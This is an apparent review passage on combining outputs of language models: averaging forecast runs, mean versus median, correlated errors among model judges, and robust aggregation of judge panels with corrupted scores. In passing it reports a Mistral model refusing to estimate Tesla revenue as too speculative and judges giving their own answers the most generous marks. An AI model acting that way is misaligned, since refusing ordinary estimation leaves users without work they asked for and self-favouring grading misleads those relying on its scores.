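The formula also predicts that five runs remove 80 percent of the noise, ten remove 90 percent and fifteen remove 93 percent. Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern on a separate set of 1,610 prediction-market questions, for which they had 50 runs each. The score improved sharply up to five runs and only modestly from five to fifteen.

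The mean, the trimmed mean and the median are nearly equal because they all estimate the same centre when the runs scatter evenly around it. With ten runs and a standard deviation of 7 points, the median and the mean typically differ by little more than one point. The median's lower precision should worsen its score by about 0.0002, but it scored 0.0002 better, so the scores do not show that any of the three is better.

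Occasional outliers have little effect on the mean because probabilities are bounded. If nine runs give 0.2 and a tenth gives 0.9, the median is 0.2 and the mean is 0.27. Even if 0.2 is exactly right, the mean's expected Brier score on that question is worse by only 0.07², or 0.0049. If this happened on one question in twenty, the average score would worsen by about 0.00025.

The choice between the mean and the median did matter for human answers to the same questions. In a survey of the general public, with an average of 49 responses per question, the median scored 0.145 and the mean 0.159 (lower is better). The mean had done better for Douven's overconfident crowd of models. The survey's majority was right much more often than that crowd's, so the mean probably lost accuracy when widely scattered answers pulled it towards 0.5.

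### A supervisor that investigates disagreements

Alur and colleagues found that forecasts became less accurate when the formula for combining them was replaced with a language model, which can read all the forecasts and judge their reasoning. A supervisor that read the ten forecasts and wrote its own scored 0.1168, and one that had to pick the best of the ten scored 0.1191, against 0.1140 for the mean. The reasoning traces showed that the supervisor gave too much weight to outlying opinions, whose influence the median and the trimmed mean reduce.

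The version that worked does its own research. It identifies where the ten runs disagree, for instance about a base rate, and searches for evidence to settle the point. It then gives a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The system uses the new forecast only when confidence is high and otherwise keeps the mean. This scored 0.1125, a further improvement of 0.0015, about a third of what averaging had achieved. The score is also slightly below the 0.1135 estimated above for unlimited runs. This is possible because new evidence can correct an error that most of the runs share, but a difference of 0.001 is too small to show that this happened.

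The runs also shared a tendency to be too cautious, which was easier to correct. Events that should have been given a probability of 0.85 often got about 0.6. The final formula multiplies the log-odds by √3, which turns 0.6 into 0.67 and 0.85 into 0.95. This lowered the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger improvement than averaging ten runs had brought. Alur and colleagues report 0.1076 both for the adjusted mean and for the complete system with its supervisor, so it is unclear how much the supervisor adds after the adjustment.

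### Marbles in a cup

The choice of rule matters far more for quantities, which have no upper limit. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked ten models how many marbles, M&Ms or quarters would fill containers such as a measuring cup or a shot glass, then filled the containers to find the true counts. Each model reasoned step by step and answered each of the 15 questions 30 times at temperature 1. The error is the distance between the estimate and the true count, divided by the true count, so 0.5 means the estimate is off by half the true count.

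| Source of the estimates | Median | Vote | Mean | One answer at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.57 | 28.1 | 80.4 | 12.8 |
| Human participants | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | n/a |

The enormous means come from mistakes in arithmetic or units. For a measuring cup that held 62 marbles, 30 runs of Mixtral 8x7B gave 30 different estimates of the number of marbles, from 0 to 73,384. The run with the highest estimate used a volume of 3,844 cubic inches for the cup, when a US cup holds about 14. That estimate alone adds more than 2,400 to the mean, while the median was 81. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones should make fewer such mistakes.

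At temperature 0, the model repeats one line of reasoning, which may still contain a slip. This is probably why GPT-3.5's single answers were so much worse than the median of its samples.

The vote works poorly for numerical answers because they seldom repeat, and the ones that do may be refusals to estimate. Asked to predict Tesla's revenue for the first quarter of 2024, a Mistral model most often answered 0 (9 of 30 runs), on the grounds that the question was too speculative. The run nearest the median gave 25.7 billion dollars, and the true figure was 21.3 billion.

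The median removed the slips but left large errors. GPT-4's median scored 1.00 on the marbles questions, the same score as answering zero to every one. GPT-4's runs contained few wild answers, so combining 30 of them barely improved on a single run.

The Tesla question comes from a second set of 15 questions, which asked for figures such as car sales or the population of New York and gave the previous year's value. Seven of the nine models tested had median errors between 0.08 and 0.10. Repeating the previous year's value every time would have scored 0.085, so these medians added little to the information in the prompt.

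The third set of questions was about Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each state in 2024. When Chuang and colleagues converted one Llama model's predictions into electoral votes, the median gave Donald Trump 194, the mean 191, the single answer 176 and the vote 148. Trump won 312. The model's predictions were biased towards the Democrats, and none of the rules for combining them removed the bias.

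### One answer each from several models

If a model's runs share most of their error, adding a second model should help more than adding a second run. *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 11B. The models estimated people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of Amazon products from photographs, with 100 photographs for each task. For the two weight tasks, each model also answered 15 times at each of five temperatures, giving 75 samples per model for each image.

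Combining those samples reduced the error only slightly compared with a single answer from the same model at temperature 0. Taking the median of three temperature-0 answers, one from each model, reduced it considerably more. Pooling all 225 samples did not significantly improve on that median.

On average, the median of the three was closer to the truth than 68 percent of individual guesses. This is partly arithmetic, because the median of three numbers is always at least as close to the truth as one of the other two. A single model sometimes had a lower error than the median, but no model was best on every task.

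Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same advantage on Fermi problems. Combining one answer from each of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on the logarithmic scale, gave an average error of 1.45 orders of magnitude. The best result from 30 runs of a single model, which was about twice as large, was 1.57. The five models still shared much of their error. Even among problems with plausible reference answers, all ten models in the study erred in the same direction on 19 percent.

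Better information can also reduce the error that the runs share. When Talebirad and colleagues added the product's title to the photograph, the median of three models' price estimates improved, with its average relative error falling from 88 to 45 percent.

### How much of a strong model's error is noise

The models in these tests of numerical estimates are old or small. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) includes much stronger ones. It uses six US surveys to test how well models predict what a household will spend, earn or expect, given its history and the state of the economy. The table shows the error on numerical questions after averaging one, two or sixteen runs. A forecast of no change scores 1, and lower scores are better.

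| Model | 1 run | 2 runs | 16 runs | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.878 | 0.879 | n/a | none |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.905 | 0.902 | n/a | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.910 | 0.910 | n/a | none |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.007 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.304 | 1.272 | 1.223 | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuned | 1.101 | 1.037 | 0.956 | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 1.164 | 1.087 | 1.017 | 12.6% |

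Fine-tuning the larger Qwen model on households' survey answers made a single run worse but the average of sixteen runs better. This is probably because households' answers vary, and a model trained to reproduce them varies too, so one run resembles the answer of a randomly chosen household rather than a best guess. If so, fine-tuning replaced some of the error shared by all runs with error specific to each run, which averaging can remove.

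With or without this fine-tuning, however, a majority vote over sixteen runs lowered the scores of both Qwen models on questions with categorical answers, such as whether someone will find work next month. The scoring weights rare and common categories equally, and a rare category that appears in only a few runs loses the vote.

Huang and colleagues did not run the leading models sixteen times, but two runs are enough to estimate roughly how much further runs could help. In the error model, a second run removes half of the squared error due to run-to-run noise, so unlimited runs could gain only about twice as much as two. The Qwen models fit this fairly well, since sixteen runs gained them between 1.9 and 2.8 times as much as two. For Claude Opus 5, the error model implies a total gain of less than 1 percent, and run-to-run noise would make up at most a percent or two of its squared error.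 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing from the second run.

The AIA Forecaster's share of 4 percent or more is higher than HouseholdBench's, perhaps because each of its runs gathers its own evidence, while the model in HouseholdBench sees only the prompt. Even for the AIA Forecaster, the gain from ten runs was small.

The remaining errors can be large. On one HouseholdBench question, the median household said it would spend or give away 5 percent of a permanent 10 percent rise in income, while the leading models predicted 30 to 40 percent.

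## Nine judges that count as two: measuring shared error

You can measure how much error agents share by taking them two at a time and calculating the correlation, r, between their errors over many questions. It is 0 if the two agents' errors show no tendency to rise and fall together, and 1 if they always move in step.

### From a correlation to an effective number

Suppose each of N agents has an error with variance V, and every pair of agents has correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors contains V once for each agent and rV once for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the mean's error:

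(V/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

The mean of n independent reports has variance V/n. The two variances are equal when

n = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

This n is the effective number. It equals N when r is 0, and 1 when r is 1. As N grows, it approaches 1/r, so a million agents whose errors correlate at 0.5 carry no more information than two independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) prove both results for panels of model judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

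If each agent's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, the correlation r is the share of the error variance that the agents have in common. However, r depends only on how errors vary around each agent's average, so it does not capture an error that is the same on every question. If every agent overestimated by 15 on average, r could still be 0 and the effective number of agents could still be N, but the mean of their estimates would also be 15 too high on average.

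### Nine models and a thousand sentence pairs

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took their majority label as correct.

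Kohli coded each answer as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, and found an average correlation of 0.391 across the 36 pairs of models. The nine models therefore count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more models with the same average correlation could raise that number to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Panels of five already averaged 1.96.

The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the items and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8 percent. Kohli simulated nine judges that made each kind of error as often as the real ones, but independently of each other. The simulation accounted for some items being harder than others, using disagreement among the human labellers to estimate difficulty. The simulated panel was right on about 94 percent of the items.

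All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. The average judge was wrong on 32 percent of the items, so if their errors were independent, we would expect about 29 items on which all were right and almost certainly none on which all were wrong. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9 percent of those answers were wrong.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, offer a model that helps explain why the panel did so little better than its members. Each agent has a hidden score on each question, made up of a shared part and an own part, and errs when the score falls below a threshold. With unlimited agents, the own parts cancel out. The vote is then wrong whenever the shared part is low enough to make more than half of the agents err. If each agent is right with probability a, and the hidden scores correlate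 at ρ, the error rate cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For Kohli's judges, a is 0.675. A correlation of 0.391 between right-or-wrong results corresponds to a ρ of about 0.59. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of about 28 percent, so even unlimited judges would be right only about 72 percent of the time. The formula assumes two possible answers and equal correlations, so the close match with the real panel may be partly luck, but it suggests that the vote was already near its limit.

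Doubtful labels may account for some of the 51 shared errors, but they are probably not the main reason the judges' errors are correlated. On 22 of these items, fewer than half of the hundred people had chosen the "correct" label. A doubtful label can make every judge look wrong at once, which raises the correlation. But on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the effective number of judges was still only 2.67. It was 1.99 on RewardBench, a benchmark where judges pick the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

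Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 did not help either, leaving the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent.

Kohli estimated an effective number of 5.79 for ten human annotators on the same items, so nine would be equivalent to about 5.5 independent annotators. This comparison favours people because the correct label is whatever most people chose, so a mistake made by most of them counts as correct. The figures show that the models tend to disagree with the human majority on the same items, but don't measure how many errors people share.

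### Why weighting gained so little

Kohli tried three alternatives to the plain vote. The first weights each judge by its accuracy. The second, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. The third gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap with other judges' errors. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the original items (MNLI), a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), a task with two candidate explanations (AlphaNLI) and RewardBench.

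| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by error correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Weighting the votes by accuracy gave nearly the same result as the plain vote because the judges were about equally accurate, ranging only from 64 to 72 percent on MNLI. On RewardBench, weights based on correlations closed a fifth of the gap between the vote's result and the prediction for independent judges, but they made the AlphaNLI result worse. Like the weights fitted to past forecasts, correlation weights are hard to learn reliably.

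The effective number describes an average with equal weights, and unequal weights can do better when some pairs of judges are more correlated than others. Here the pairwise correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Putting all the weight on one judge is also a weighting scheme, and on SNLI the best judge closed nearly half of the gap. Kohli therefore goes too far in concluding that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel.

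Finding the best judge requires some items with known answers, and the best judge on one task may not be the best on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI and RewardBench, but on MNLI it was right only 68.3 percent of the time, less often than the panel. Still, a developer who has a few hundred labelled items for the task should compare the vote with each judge alone before paying for all nine.

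### Which models err together

Choosing models from different developers does not necessarily make a panel more independent. Kohli found the highest correlations between Claude and Gemini (0.60) and between GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), while the two OpenAI models correlated at 0.44, as did the two from Meta. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with an effective number of 1.93.

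Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared far more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if models chose at random among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

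Kim and colleagues then estimated how this agreement depends on the models' traits. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often than two average models, while sharing a developer added about 2 points. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer added 7, and a shared base architecture added 8.

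A Google model and one from the company Writer had no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. A panel that included both would in effect have counted one model twice.

The chance figures are probably too low, because they assume that models are equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. Independent models will often agree on a wrong option if it is much more plausible than the others. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, since good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. As models improve, such cases make up a larger share of their apparent errors, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

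Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, and compared the ratings with a human's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between model and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This is the closest of their tests to combining numerical scores, but the correlation probably overstates the shared error, because when the human rates a résumé too low, both models appear to have rated it too high.

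Newer models also show more correlated errors among more accurate judges. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from a later version of RewardBench. The three were right 92 percent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as 1.41 independent judges. Five small open models were right 66 percent of the time, had an error correlation of 0.20 and counted as 2.77 independent judges.

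The three strong models were nevertheless a much better panel. Their majority vote was right on 93.3 percent of the pairs, compared with 70.5 percent for the five small models. A mixed panel of six frontier models and the five small ones had an effective number of 3.83 and was right on 91.5 percent. The effective number compares a panel with independent agents that are as accurate as its own members, so it cannot rank panels whose members differ in accuracy.

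Models also failed together on a test of national law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with the 60 percent on Helm. If it is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, it is automatically 100 percent when only one model gets a question wrong and at least 50 percent when two do.

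The majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost 10 points above their average accuracy, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help.

At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues infer that the group "knows" the answer. But at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right on 98.7 percent of four-option questions, so the 98.4 percent figure is no evidence of hidden knowledge that a better rule could recover.

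Some shared errors come from the way the question is written. Of the five questions that all 15 models missed, one was about a government resolution whose text was not in the prompt. Two others had "both" or "none" as the correct answer, and the models tended to prefer a concrete option. Adding the resolution's text to the prompt might correct all 15 models, which no rule for combining their answers could do.

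### When luck looks like a shared mistake

Forecasts raise a different problem, because even a perfect forecaster cannot know every outcome. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus that had already resolved. The models' errors, defined as forecast minus outcome, had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. The average was 0.78 after removing 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

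The formula gives an effective number of 1.18 for the three models. Spiro describes them as a single oracle with noise and puts the number at about 1.3, but that is 1/0.77, the limit the formula approaches as more models are added.

Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when they share no mistakes. If two people forecast a 0.5 probability of heads for every toss of a fair coin, their errors are both −0.5 when it lands heads and both +0.5 when it lands tails. The correlation is exactly 1, even though 0.5 is the best possible forecast.

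The outcome enters both errors. We can split each error into two parts:

forecast − outcome = (forecast − true probability) + (true probability − outcome)

The first part is the forecaster's mistake and the second is luck, which is the same for everyone. If luck has a variance of 0.15 and each forecaster's mistakes have a variance of 0.05, the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.15/0.20, or 0.75, even when their mistakes are independent. This is close to what Spiro found.

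Luck probably does not explain all of Spiro's result, however. The Metaculus community's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. Since even a perfect forecaster's Brier score includes luck, the variance due to luck is unlikely to be much higher than that. The models' errors had a variance of about 0.16, and with a correlation of 0.77, a typical pair shared about 0.125 of this. Subtracting 0.084 from both numbers leaves about 0.04 out of 0.08, a correlation of roughly 0.5. Without the 154 suspect questions, the same calculation gives about 0.6. Some of this remaining correlation may come from news that the community had and the models lacked.

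The figure of 1.18 is still useful for predicting how much averaging will help. It implies the mean of the three forecasts has an error variance only about 15 percent lower than a single model's. Averaging doesn't remove error due to luck or shared mistakes, though only the shared mistakes are a fault in the models.

Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, citing *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014). That paper concerns numerical estimates of quantities such as next quarter's unemployment rate, not probabilities of yes/no events, so the human correlations are probably not directly comparable to Spiro's.

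*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), apparently an early draft of the paper, suggests that the correlation between people's errors can be much higher than 0.3. It examined 40 sets of laboratory estimates of quantities such as temperatures and prices, as well as economists' forecasts of six US indicators. The mean's error was 37 percent smaller than the average individual's for the laboratory estimates, but only 21 percent smaller for the economic forecasts.

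Averaging a large group's estimates removes almost all of the error specific to each member, so a small improvement implies that much of the error is shared. If individual and shared errors both follow a normal curve, these improvements imply correlations of roughly 0.5 for the laboratory estimates and 0.8 for the economists. An unexpected recession, for instance, would throw off all the economists' forecasts. Human forecasters might look about as correlated as Spiro's models on a comparable measure.

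### What shared error does to the median

Because a shared error moves the mean and the median equally, the choice between them affects only the own errors.

Suppose nine agents each have an error variance of 1, half of it shared, and their individual errors are normally distributed. The mean reduces the variance of the individual errors to 0.111 of its original size, and the median reduces it to about 0.166. The total error variance is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.111 ≈ 0.56 for the mean and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.166 ≈ 0.58 for the median. The table gives the same calculation for other proportions of shared variance.

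| Shared part of the variance | Mean of nine | Median of nine | Extra variance of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.166 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 0.289 | 0.333 | 15% |
| 0.391 | 0.459 | 0.492 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 5% |
| 0.77 | 0.796 | 0.808 | 2% |

With half of the variance shared, neither rule could reduce the variance below 0.5 with any number of agents. The median's lower precision also matters much less than it does with independent errors, because it affects only the unshared part of the error, which is now small.

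The median therefore protects against occasional wild answers with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. If one agent's report is off by ten standard deviations, it moves the mean by 10/9, which adds about 1.2 to the expected squared error on that question, but it barely moves the median. When half of the variance is shared, using the median adds only about 0.027 more squared error on an ordinary question than using the mean, so the median is worth using if such slips occur on more than about one question in 45. With independent errors, they would have to occur on more than about one in 22. The case for the median is weaker when agents report probabilities, because the bounded scale limits how far a wild answer can move the mean.

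These figures are for panels in which all pairs of agents are equally correlated. If only some agents share an error, the mean and the median can differ a great deal. Suppose five of nine agents overestimate by 9 and the other four are exactly right. The median is then too high by 9 and the mean by 5. If only four agents overestimate, the median is exactly right and the mean is too high by 4.

Hossain and colleagues found signs of groups of judges with correlated errors in a panel of ten, made up of five small models with two prompts each. The panel's majority was wrong on 319 RewardBench pairs, and removing one such group would have corrected 104 of them. This count omits any correct majorities that the removal would have overturned, so it does not show that the panel would improve overall.

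An average correlation can also hide a group like this. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues kept the judges' votes fixed but reversed the reference answers on some pairs. They chose pairs where the judges most swayed by response order had strongly supported the response that the reversal made wrong. As they reversed more answers, up to a fifth of the total, the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority was wrong more often. The correlation fell because one group of judges was now often wrong where the others were right. A developer who uses the median needs to know whether any group that errs together makes up half of the panel, and the effective number does not show this.

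## Judge panels with corrupted scores

A model that grades answers may refuse the task, return text that the scoring program cannot read, or give every answer top marks. The panel then contains a score unrelated to the answer, and the combining rule determines how far that score moves the result.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) introduced the plain average for such panels. At the time, most developers who used a model as a judge relied on a single large one, usually GPT-4. Verga and colleagues replaced it with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel used the majority verdict when judges marked answers right or wrong, and the mean when they gave scores from 1 to 5, because three judges often produced no clear majority on that scale. The graded models ranked in the same order when the panel instead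 used the majority score where there was one and the mean otherwise.

The panel agreed with human graders better than GPT-4 did on three sets of factual questions, and it cost seven to eight times less. On one set, its agreement with people was 0.76, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Combining the judges explains little of this gap, since Haiku alone reached 0.75 and all three members beat GPT-4. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its agreement to 0.73. On another set, each model received its most generous marks from itself. The panel was more useful against this favouritism, because two judges from other companies can outvote a biased one.

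### How judges fail

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) examines what happens when a judge fails outright, which Verga and colleagues did not study. It uses 13 open-weight judges with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. When the scoring program cannot read a judge's output, it records a zero on every attribute.

This never happened on UltraFeedback, a set of answers rated by GPT-4, and happened in 0.6 percent of cases on HelpSteer 2, where people gave the ratings. On HelpSteer 3, which has prompts in many languages, judges failed 3.4 percent of the time on average, and the smallest judge, Gemma 4B, failed 33 percent of the time. Including the three Claude models that also judged HelpSteer 3 raises the average to 6 percent, which implies that the Claude models failed about 17 percent of the time, so the problem is not limited to small models.

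How much a zero distorts the result depends on the scale. HelpSteer 2 scores run from 0 to 4, so a zero is the worst possible score. On HelpSteer 3, the score is the difference in quality between two responses, so zero means they are equally good. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), five models score medical answers for harm, and a model's output that stayed unreadable after several retries would count as 0.0. If 0.0 means harmless, the failure would be recorded as a rating of harmless, though no such failure occurred in the reported runs.

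A scoring program can detect when a judge's output is unreadable, so it can leave that judge out. The code for *No-Harm-Jury* contains a version that does this, although the reported runs used a different one. Leaving out unreadable scores deals with this failure better than any combining rule, because it keeps the false zero out of the scores being combined.

Scores that are consistently too high or too low are harder to spot, since each one is valid on its own. On UltraFeedback, the Claude judges scored truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than GPT-4 did, while several smaller models scored it higher by similar amounts. If a judge's bias appears on every answer, a developer who has some answers with known scores can easily correct it by subtracting the judge's average error on those answers from its other scores.

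Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, tested this kind of distortion with ten judges, each scoring a different quality, such as clarity or truthfulness. The target was a score from a Llama model playing one of 14 characters. When the researchers made the judges too harsh or too generous, the mean explained up to 40 percent less of the variation in the target. Two rules that learned from past scores were affected much less.

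These results support calibration more than they count against averaging. Before any distortion, the mean explained 50 percent of the variation and the best learned rule explained 58 percent. Fitting a straight line to the mean, which corrects only its level and spread, raised the mean's share to 54 percent. The median would need the same correction.

### The geometric median

Acharya and colleagues use a model of failure that goes back to Peter Huber. With probability a, a judge gives a bad score, which can be anything. Otherwise its score scatters around the true one. The expected error of the mean is then

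a × (average bad score − true score)

If the true score is 3 and 30 percent of scores turn into zeros, the mean is too low by 0.9 on average, however many judges there are. Acharya and colleagues prove that this error can be arbitrarily large if the bad scores can be. On a scale from 0 to 4, however, it cannot exceed 4 times the fraction of bad scores, which is 1.2 points when 30 percent are bad.

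The proposed method, RoPoLL, keeps the panel but replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' reports. RoPoLL is meant for judges that score several attributes at once, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. With a single attribute, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

No formula gives the geometric median directly, so a program finds it step by step:

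1. Start from the mean.
2. Give each judge a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate.
3. Take the weighted average as the new estimate, and repeat until it stops moving.

Suppose the true scores on two attributes are both 2.5. Two good judges report (2, 2) and (3, 3), and a bad judge reports (0, 5). The mean is (1.67, 3.33), which is 1.18 away from the truth. The median of each attribute gives (2, 3), which is 0.71 away. The geometric median is (2.21, 2.79), which is 0.41 away. It is computed by repeatedly reweighting the judges, and the bad judge's weight falls from a third to 23 percent after the first reweighting and to about 12 percent by the end.

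A minority of bad judges can push the geometric median outside the range of honest scores on an attribute, which they cannot do to the ordinary median. Suppose two good judges both give 4 for correctness, but one gives 2 and the other 3 for verbosity. If a bad judge gives 0 for correctness and 2.5 for verbosity, the median for correctness is still 4, but the geometric median's correctness score falls to 3.71.

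If one of three judges is bad, the geometric median is at most 1.15 times as far from the truth as the worse of the two good judges. This guarantee follows from geometry alone, so it holds even if the good judges make the same mistakes. But in that case both may be far from the truth, and the guarantee allows the geometric median to be slightly further away still.

*No-Harm-Jury* uses the ordinary median but overstates how well it protects against unreliable jurors. If two of the five jurors are unreliable, the median stays within the range of the other three jurors' scores, but it need not equal their median, as the paper concludes. For example, if the reliable jurors report 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the other two report 1, the panel's median is 0.3 rather than 0.2.

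### Four kinds of injected corruption

Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three on all three datasets. They replaced each judge's score on each answer with a bad one at rates from 0 to 50 percent, independently for each judge. The bad scores were of four kinds:

- zeros on every attribute;
- mirrored scores, so that a true 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 became a 1;
- random extremes, with each attribute set to the top or bottom of the scale by a coin toss;
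- unbounded scores, which could be thousands of points off the scale.

They measured the error as the square root of the average squared gap from the reference scores. The table gives their main results.

| Corruption | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| None | best, or nearly so | typically 0.9% worse than the mean, at most 6.4% |
| Random extremes, 30% (HelpSteer 2) | about 1.45 | 1.18 |
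| Unbounded, 40% (HelpSteer 2) | 4,951 | 9.2 |
| Zeros or mirrored scores, up to 50% | within about 0.3 of the geometric median | within about 0.3 of the mean |

The low cost on clean data is believable for judges that share much of their error.

The result for random extremes is a real gain, with 19 percent less error from the same three judges. Acharya and colleagues also note that this panel, with 38 billion parameters in total, beat Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion and scored 1.55 under the same corruption. That comparison is weak evidence about model size, because a single judge has no other scores to offset a corrupt one. Even the plain mean of the small panel did better than the large model.

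The unbounded case is much less impressive than the ratio of 540 to 1 suggests. On a scale from 0 to 4, no valid score can be off by more than 4 on an attribute. Even if the error of 9.2 combines all five attributes, the largest possible error for valid scores would be 8.9, so both rules did worse than any valid set of scores could. Clipping scores to the scale, or rejecting those outside it, would remove the unbounded case and leave something close to random extremes. A few of the real scores that Acharya and colleagues collected fell outside the HelpSteer 2 scale, but the lowest was −1.

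Acharya and colleagues also replaced some scores with the true score plus moderate random noise. The mean did slightly better than the geometric median here, as theory predicts for unbiased errors. All the rules became more accurate as the share of replaced scores rose, which implies that the noisy copies of the truth were better than the judges' own scores. They take this as evidence that their method's advantage comes from resisting bias rather than noise. That is true of the corruption they injected, but the experiment does not show how often real judges fail in a biased way. They say the most important next step is a large test on natural failures.

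### When bad scores agree

The geometric median made little difference for two kinds of corruption, mirrored scores and zeros, even though zeros are the most common natural failure. Acharya and colleagues' explanation is that both can leave the mean unchanged on a bounded scale. But mirrored scores do so only when the true score is in the middle of the scale, and zeros only when the true score is zero. If the true score is 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and 30 percent of scores are bad, zeros lower the mean by 0.9 on average, mirrored scores by 0.6 and random extremes by only 0.3. If the geometric median helps more when the mean shifts more, as their explanation implies, it should have helped most with zeros.

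Agreement between the bad scores explains the results better. Two judges that both fail with a zero report the same point, and two mirrored scores also coincide. In a panel of three, the geometric median then equals that bad point, whatever the good judge reports. Two sets of random extremes on five attributes coincide only once in 32 times, so two judges that fail this way usually report different points.

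A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the good judges are exactly right, every bad score is off by the same amount D, and each of three judges fails independently with probability a. The expected squared errors are

mean: D² × (a + 2a²)/3

geometric median: D² × (3a² − 2a³)

The second expression is D² times the probability that at least two of the three judges fail. The two expressions are equal when a is 1/6. The geometric median is more accurate than the mean when a is below 1/6, and less accurate when a is above it.

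| Share of bad scores | Chance of a bad majority | Error of the mean | Error of the geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.20 D | 0.17 D |
| 20% | 10.4% | 0.31 D | 0.32 D |
| 30% | 21.6% | 0.40 D | 0.46 D |
| 40% | 35.2% | 0.49 D | 0.59 D |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.58 D | 0.71 D |

If D is 3, the two rules differ by about 0.2 when 30 percent of scores are bad, which fits the small gaps that Acharya and colleagues found. Real judges also make ordinary errors, so the crossover will not be exactly at 1/6. But a rule that tolerates "up to half" bad judges can do worse than the mean well before half the scores are bad, because a panel of three will often contain two bad scores by chance.

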